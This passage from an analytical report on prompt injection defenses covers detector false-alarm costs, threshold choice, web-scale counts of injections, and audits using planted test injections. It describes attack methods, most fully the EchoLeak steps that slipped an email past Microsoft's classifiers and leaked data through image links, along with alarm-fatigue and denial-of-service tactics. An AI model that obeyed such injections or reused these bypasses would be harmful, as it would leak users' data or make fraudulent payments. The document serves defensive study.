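Blocking suits short, replaceable inputs. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* that blocking a long document can amount to a denial of service. In their example, a 50-page financial report becomes useless to the agent because of one injected sentence.

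SONAR removes only part of the text. A small language model estimates whether each sentence supports the user's request, contradicts it or is unrelated to it. SONAR then deletes the sentences that fit worst, along with closely related neighbors. In its developers' tests, this reduced attack success to nearly zero while keeping most of the useful text. But SONAR might also delete an important, unexpected fact because it looks unrelated to the request.

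Operators can also send flagged inputs to a second detector. If it also catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of benign inputs, the 10,000 daily alerts in the earlier example shrink to about 108, of which eight are real. This assumes that the two detectors make independent errors, but the second may well misclassify the same texts as the first. Some language models used as judges also had very high false positive rates.

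Deterministic rules can take even less effort to operate. Among these rules, Gavish lists user confirmation, sanitizing URLs, and limits on which tools an agent may use in sequence. Google can change them through a configuration file, and can block a newly discovered attack by its text pattern before retraining any detector. A narrow pattern should cause few false alarms, but an attacker can avoid it by rewording the text.

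### When people stop believing the alarms

Human review quickly becomes impractical. At one minute per alert, reviewing 10,000 alerts takes 167 hours, so about 21 analysts would spend a full working day to find nine injections.

Asking users for confirmation whenever the detector flags something spreads the work but does not make the alerts more credible. Suppose a user gives an agent 20 tasks a day, each involving 50 documents. At a false positive rate of 1%, the user gets a needless question in about eight tasks a day. If one document in 100,000 contains an injection, a real one arrives every 100 days on average, by which time the user has answered some 800 needless questions and has probably learned to click "yes".

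Axelsson found no experiments on how intrusion analysts respond to false alarms, but drew on research about operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. It suggested that most people would lose faith in an alarm long before half of its alerts were false. Axelsson also cited a point from 1948 that an intruder should try to get around an alarm system during normal working hours, because guards who are used to false alarms are more likely to be lax when it goes off. An attacker could make an agent's user lax in the same way by first sending several harmless messages that trigger warnings, and then a real injection.

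*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm is too costly, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It analyzes policies that wait before responding to a signal. An email provider could similarly wait for several flagged messages from a sender before acting. Suppose one sender in 100,000 is an attacker who puts an injection in every message. With the detector from the earlier example, one flagged message raises the probability that the sender is an attacker to 0.09%. Two flagged messages in a row raise it to 7.5%, and three raise it to 88%.

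Waiting has two weaknesses. The first message may already have done the damage. The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but a harmless newsletter that triggers the detector once will probably trigger it every week.

### Alarms that an attacker wants

An attacker who cannot hijack an agent may still be able to keep it from working. Anyone who can post a comment on a product page can put a crude injection in it that every detector recognizes. If the system blocks the whole page, agents can no longer read the product's description or price. A competitor might want this, and it takes no skill because the attacker wants the injection to be caught.

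Ma and colleagues' results show that a failed attack can still hurt the user. With PIGuard in place, the static attack never succeeded against the agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the agent completed the user's task under attack in only 30.6% of cases, compared with 42.4% without a detector. Ordinary false alarms account for part of the gap, but correct detections can also stop the agent from finishing a task. In the unpaid bill example, PIGuard deleted the injection but left nothing for the agent to pay.

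Redacting single sentences limits this kind of sabotage when the injected text is separate from the rest. Showing the user which source caused the alarm also helps, because the user can then get the information another way.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Let C be the cost of a false alarm and L the expected loss from an injection that gets through. L includes the chance that the agent ignores the injection. If p is the probability that a particular input contains an injection, flagging it is worthwhile when

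p > C / (C + L)

With a false alarm that costs $1 and an expected loss of $1,000, the system should flag anything with a probability above about 0.1%.

A detector's score is usually not the probability that an input contains an injection. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of injections and benign texts gives a text a score of 0.99, and that this is the correct probability for such a mixture. If only one input in 100,000 contains an injection, the probability that the same text contains one is about 0.1%. A threshold of 0.99 would therefore suit the costs just described. The common default of 0.5 would make sense only if a missed injection cost 100,000 times as much as a false alarm.

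Few classifiers produce accurate scores, even for the mix of data they were trained on. Jacob and colleagues had to raise Prompt Guard's threshold to 0.99988 to bring its false positive rate down to about 1%. An operator therefore has to measure error rates at several thresholds and compare their costs. The next table makes this comparison using the detection rates of the larger PromptShield model, assuming a million inputs and ten injections a day, and a loss of $1,000 for each injection that gets through. The last three columns show the daily gain over having no detector, for three possible costs of a false alarm.

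| False positive rate | Injections caught | False alarms | Gain at $0.01 each | Gain at $1 each | Gain at $10 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 10,000 | $9,380 | −$520 | −$90,520 |
| 0.5% | 8.8 | 5,000 | $8,730 | $3,780 | −$41,220 |
| 0.1% | 6.5 | 1,000 | $6,520 | $5,530 | −$3,470 |
| 0.05% | 4.8 | 500 | $4,750 | $4,250 | −$250 |

If a false alarm only triggers a second check that costs a cent, the most sensitive setting is best. If it costs a dollar of someone's time, a false alarm rate of 0.1% is the best of the four. If it ruins a task worth $10, the company would do better with no detector than with one at any of these settings.

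The loss from a missed injection varies just as much. An agent that can only summarize text puts less at risk than one that can transfer money, so a company might use different thresholds for the two. It could also apply a low threshold only before an agent takes an irreversible action.

Retraining a detector can change which threshold works best. *PIDS-Bench* trained the same DeBERTa detector five times on the same data, and the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. An operator who regularly retrains a classifier on new attacks, as Google does, has to measure its error rates again each time.

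The detection rates in the cost table come from simple attack templates and would be lower for ordinary-looking injections. At a false positive rate of 0.1% and $1 per false alarm, the detector breaks even if it catches one injection in ten.

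## What counts of injections in the wild can show

The best threshold in the cost comparison depends on an assumed rate of ten injections per million inputs, and no operator can look up the true rate. Several groups have counted injections on the web, but they searched mainly for blunt phrases, so their counts provide very little information about injections that look like ordinary text.

### Google's scan of the public web

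*AI threats in the wild* (Google, April 2026) reports a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of websites. Each monthly snapshot holds 2 to 3 billion pages, mostly static pages from the English-speaking web, including blogs and forums. Most social media is missing because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling.

The researchers narrowed down the pages in three steps:

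1. A text search picked out pages with common injection phrases, such as commands to ignore instructions or sentences addressed to an AI.
2. Gemini judged the intent of the suspicious text and whether it belonged to the page's narrative or seemed out of place.
3. People reviewed the results.

In early experiments, most of the phrase search hits were harmless. Research papers, educational posts and security articles quote injections to explain them, and a phrase search matches these quotations as well as actual attacks.

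The injections that remained mostly fell into six categories:

- pranks, such as invisible text asking an assistant to change its tone
- guidance asking assistants to add relevant context to a summary
- promotion of one business over others, in some cases apparently written by automated marketing software
- attempts to keep AI agents away, including a lure to a page that never stops loading
- attempts to steal data
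- attempts to destroy data, such as commands to delete all the files on a user's computer

Google labeled only the last two categories malicious. The data-theft attempts were few and crude, and the example Google published was a website author's experiment. Google found no significant number of attacks using the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025, and considered the file-deletion command unlikely to work.

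The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the number of cases at either date. A 32% rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. If cases occur independently, chance alone could easily produce the smaller rise, since two counts of that size typically differ by about eight, but it could not plausibly produce the larger one.

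The report also does not state whether the researchers adjusted for the size of the snapshots. A snapshot of 3 billion pages would contain 50% more injections than one of 2 billion even if injections were equally common in both. The report does not specify whether they counted pages or websites, either. A single site owner who adds a hidden line to a page template can put the same injection on thousands of pages.

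### Other counts, with and without a total

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports full numbers for a similar search. The researchers processed about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They searched for 3,963 phrases because the trained detectors and perplexity filters they considered would have taken too much computation. They then reviewed the matches by hand, judging similar ones in groups.

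Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were injections. They were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about 8 in a million pages and 11 in a million hosts. Site owners wrote 81% of the injections. Users' comments accounted for only 2%, and most of the rest came from other outside contributors, such as people who post job advertisements.

Khodayari and colleagues added injections from two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387. More than half are meant to disrupt AI processing, typically by asking for random numbers or other nonsense, while 4,093 are meant to protect personal data or copyrighted text and 3,096 to expose bots. Only 13 are meant to steal data. Another 48 promote a job candidate. Of all these counts, this is the most relevant to hidden text in résumés, but the 48 come from web pages, so they can't be used to estimate how many résumés sent to employers contain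 such text.

The researchers also checked older copies of the Common Crawl pages that had an injection in October 2025. Among pages with an archived copy, 93% already had an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. These percentages don't establish that injections became more common, because the check left out pages whose owners had removed an injection before October 2025. The total a year earlier could have been just as high.

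Security companies have published smaller collections. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described 12 cases from its monitoring data in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), along with 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing an injection. It reported that 14.2% of the injections in its data were meant to destroy data, but did not give the total number of injections, so readers cannot tell how many that percentage represents.

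Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten injections that the security company Forcepoint found in April 2026 using four trigger phrases. One of the sites, which tries to get agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, is also on Unit 42's list, so adding the two counts would count it twice.

| Source | Injections counted | Out of | Method | Publisher's interest |
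|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Not published; malicious cases up 32% | 2–3 billion pages per snapshot | Phrases, Gemini, human review | Sells AI and security products |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 12,075, on 9,676 pages | 1.2 billion web addresses | Phrases, human review | Academic publication |
| Palo Alto Networks | 12 described; total not published | Not published | Company monitoring data | Sells protection against injections |
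| Sewani | 10 | Not published | Four phrases, then analysis of each case | Employer sells protection against injections |

The collections differ in makeup as well as size. About 1% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found contained destructive commands, compared with 14.2% in Unit 42's data. About 87% of the injections they found were invisible to human visitors, whereas the most common delivery method in Unit 42's data was plain visible text, at 37.8%. The definitions differ somewhat, and a security company's monitoring data may include more suspicious sites than a general web archive.

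Repeated wording is also hard to interpret. Sewani argues that injection templates shared across sites suggest organized tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates made up 95% of their injections, but they don't see this as proof of coordination. Site owners may be copying a well-known trick from one another. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither the Google nor the Forcepoint researchers found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

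Counts of malicious agent add-ons cover more than prompt injection, because an add-on can run harmful code without containing an injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that the security company ESET found thousands of malicious instances and tens of thousands of suspicious ones in the first half of 2026. Estimating an injection rate would also require the number of add-ons examined and the share of malicious ones that use injections.

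### Correcting for missed injections

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections in their collection try to replace the model's task rather than subtly persuade it. But their search phrases were variants of commands to override instructions, change roles or reveal private context, so the search could hardly have found anything else. They acknowledge that the search may miss implicit, disguised and non-English injections, and they describe their count as a lower bound.

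A detector's count has the same problem. With π, d and f again standing for the base rate, the detection rate and the false positive rate, the share of inputs that the detector flags is

q = πd + (1 − π)f

Solving for the base rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

π = (q − f) / (d − f)

Suppose a company's detector flags 0.2% of inputs and has a false positive rate of 0.15%. The estimated base rate of injections then depends heavily on what share of injections the detector catches.

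| Detection rate | Estimated base rate | Injections in 100,000 inputs | Injections missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.06% | 56 | 6 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 100 | 50 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 508 | 457 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 5,882 | 5,824 |

The detector raises about 200 flags in every row. An analyst who reviewed all 200 would find between 50 and 60 real injections in each of the first three rows. To tell the rows apart, the analyst would have to examine the unflagged inputs.

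The estimate is just as sensitive to the false positive rate. At a detection rate of 90%, raising the false positive rate from 0.15% to 0.19% lowers the estimated base rate from 0.06% to 0.01%. If the false positive rate is above 0.2%, the estimate becomes negative. Measuring a false positive rate of 0.15% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points takes about 150,000 inputs known to be harmless.

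The formula also needs a detection rate, and no single rate fits all injections. Trained classifiers catch most blunt commands but have caught as few as 3% of benign-worded instructions in documents. Suppose the 100,000 inputs contain 300 ordinary-looking injections in addition to the blunt ones, and the detector catches 1% of those 300. This would add about three flags to a total of 200, but that total varies by about 14 through chance alone, so the operator could not tell whether the 300 injections existed.

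Human review removes most false alarms, so the correction simplifies to q/d. Khodayari and colleagues found 8 injections per million pages, which would imply a true rate of about 9 per million if their phrases catch 90% of all injections, and about 800 per million if they catch 1%. A vendor's count of blocked injections is usually harder to correct, because it omits missed injections and may also include false alarms.

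### From a page to a loss

An injection on a web page does no harm unless an agent reads it, obeys it and takes an action that causes damage. Some injections fail at each step, and the web scans count only the pages that contain injections.

Many of these injections never reach a model. About half of those in Khodayari and colleagues' combined collection are in HTTP headers, technical information that a web server sends with a page. An agent that extracts only a page's text would discard them. The researchers also found lower injection rates among the 10,000 most popular domains, so agents that mainly visit well-known sites would encounter fewer injections than the average suggests.

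To test whether models obey the injections, the researchers asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 different injections, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% for HTML and 0.2% for the server's raw response. Small open models obeyed in 8% of their plain-text runs, while commercial models obeyed in 0.6% of their runs across all formats.

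These rates depend on more than the models' resistance to injection. Many raw responses were too long for the models, and a quarter of those runs ended in an error. Converting a page to plain text may also have removed some injections along with the headers and comments, in which case models followed the remaining ones more than 3.9% of the time. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway, so a model's warning is not enough unless the surrounding software acts on it.

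If agents visited pages at random and obeyed 0.6% of the injections, a known blunt injection would take effect about once per 20 million pages read. Most of these hijacks would produce only nonsense or a changed tone. The calculation leaves out injections that the search missed, which may be better at influencing agents.

Some reports treat the presence of injections as evidence that attacks worked. AI News (2026) reported that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", although Google had reported only what was written on the pages. Forcepoint calls its ten findings "working attacks" in marketing material, but Sewani reports no agent that obeyed one. One of the ten mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest, so it may have been part of an exercise.

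A similar discrepancy appears in coverage of two campaigns that Zscaler, another security company, described in July 2026. One tried to get agents to make payments, and the other promoted a fake cryptocurrency site. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) states that the campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler itself reported attempts, and it tested the sites on an agent it had built.

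### EchoLeak and other incidents

A documented incident can establish that an attack is possible, even if nobody knows how common it is. The clearest example for ordinary-looking injections is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. The security firm Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the discoverers' account:

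1. An outsider sends an employee an email with instructions that appear to be meant for the employee. The email never mentions AI or Copilot, and Microsoft's injection classifiers let it through.
2. The email is divided into sections that look like guides to different workplace topics, such as onboarding or leave. Each section repeats the instructions, which makes Copilot more likely to retrieve one of them when the employee asks an ordinary question.
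3. The instructions tell Copilot to include the most sensitive information available to it in a web address.
4. Copilot's answer presents this address as an image, in a format that Microsoft's link filter does not recognize. The employee's browser automatically requests the image through a trusted Microsoft service, which passes the data to the attacker.

The account is direct evidence that an injection passed a deployed detector, because Aim Labs carried out the attack itself. Microsoft fixed the flaw and listed it as CVE-2025-32711. But the details about the classifiers come from Aim Labs, which sells protection against such attacks. *EchoLeak* (2025), a later case study, includes the bypass in its timeline but draws on Aim Labs' work, so it doesn't independently confirm it.

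Ravia attributes the bypass to the email's wording, which is plausible, but the account does not compare the email with a version that mentions AI. The email was also unusual in that it repeated the same instructions under unrelated headings and asked for information from outside the email. Ravia considers that request the attack's main warning sign, and a detector that looked for such requests might have caught it. Ravia considers detecting instructions that seem to address a human reader inherently difficult but not impossible.

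EchoLeak proves that at least one such email could get past the classifiers Microsoft was using and steal data. It cannot be used to estimate their detection rate, since Aim Labs may have tried one email or hundreds. It also does not show that criminals used the method. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

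EchoLeak was an unusually advanced version of a common problem. Willison (2025) notes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that similar attacks had already worked on a dozen products by putting private data into links. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists another Copilot flaw, from March 2026, as an injection flaw that could disclose information, with no known exploitation.

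The attacks by criminals look much cruder. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, some disguised with invisible characters or encoded text. The company knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a deployed ad-checking system. SC Media reports that, in the payment campaign Zscaler described, researchers traced ten code repositories to sites that asked agents for small payments, for instance to settle a copyright dispute. The fake cryptocurrency site used a familiar command to ignore earlier context.

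Criminals may also write ordinary-looking injections that these collections miss. The criminal injections in them were found largely because they contained suspicious phrases or hidden text, whereas researchers publish their own attacks. The EchoLeak email would not match either of the example phrases Google gives for its search.

### Targeted attacks and future attacks

A low average rate can hide a high risk for a few people. Suppose an email provider handles a billion messages a day, and an attacker sends ten injections to each of ten employees in one company's finance department. The provider's injection rate rises by only one in ten million. But if each of those employees receives 100 messages that day, a tenth of their mail contains an injection.

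Web archives contain no private email or calendar invitations. They can also miss injections on the open web, because a malicious site can send the injection only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else. Khodayari and colleagues point out this limitation in Common Crawl.

Past rates also reflect what attackers could gain at the time. Google argues that injections used to be hard to write and unreliable, since even a hijacked system often failed to carry out the malicious action. More capable agents are more valuable targets, and attackers can use their own agents to reduce the cost of an attack. Google therefore expects injections to grow in number and sophistication.

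There are signs of a market for prompt injection tools. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that criminals on closed forums have moved from discussing injections to developing and selling tools. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, puts the starting price at about $150 a month. An advertisement does not prove that a tool works or that anyone has bought it, and Proofpoint, the source of these findings, sells security products. Still, if criminals can rent such tools, more targets will be exposed to attackers who lack the skill to write a good injection themselves.

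Better detectors can change the mix of attacks. If they stop nearly all blunt commands, attackers have more reason to write inconspicuous ones. The number of flags could then fall while the number of successful attacks rises.

### Random audits and planted injections

A random audit can find injections that a detector misses. The operator selects inputs without regard to their scores, and people check each one together with the user's request. If n inputs contain no injections, the 95% upper bound on the base rate, p, follows from

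(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

An audit of 3,000 inputs that finds nothing therefore gives an upper bound of about 0.1%.

Such an audit would have removed much of the uncertainty in the example with 200 flags. Suppose analysts confirm 50 of those flags as injections and find none in a random sample of 3,000 unflagged inputs. At most about 100 of the 99,800 unflagged inputs are then likely to contain an injection. This puts the base rate between 0.05% and 0.15% and the detection rate at 33% or higher. If the detection rate were 10%, the sample would have contained about 14 injections, so finding none practically rules out a rate that low.

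At one minute per input, the audit takes 50 hours, which is feasible for many companies. Much lower base rates are harder to confirm. To show that injections make up less than 0.001% of inputs, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 inputs without finding one, which would take 5,000 hours and require reading private messages.

Auditors can use their time better by concentrating on inputs that an agent read shortly before sending data outside the company, moving money or deleting files. An injection that causes harm through one of these actions would be in that group, even if its wording is ordinary. Auditors would still need a general sample to find injections that only distort a summary.

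Human reviewers miss injections as well, especially when nothing in the text shows whether the sender had the authority to make a request. The operator can measure how often they do by hiding known injections in the sample. If reviewers find 80% of them, the upper bound from 3,000 inputs judged clean rises from 0.1% to about 0.125%.

Planted injections can test the detector in the same way. The operator sends harmless test injections to dedicated accounts through the normal system, then records whether the detector flagged each one and whether the agent acted on it. Because the operator knows how many it sent, it can count the ones the detector missed.

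If the detector flags ten of 100 planted ordinary-looking injections, its detection rate for that kind of injection is between about 5% and 18%, with 95% confidence. If most real injections were of the same kind, the company with 0.2% of inputs flagged could estimate a base rate between 0.3% and 1.1%. Blunt injections need a separate test, because a combined detection rate would depend on how many of each kind the testers planted.

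In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney describes a small laboratory test from August 2026. The testers defined success in advance, then sent benign and injected emails to a summarizer. The injection worked every time, but the summarizer had no defenses, so the result doesn't show how well detectors work. An operator could repeat the test with a detector switched on, using injections that match the topic and tone of the company's own mail.

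Planted tests cover only the attacks that testers think of, so testers need to keep writing new ones and include some adaptive attacks.
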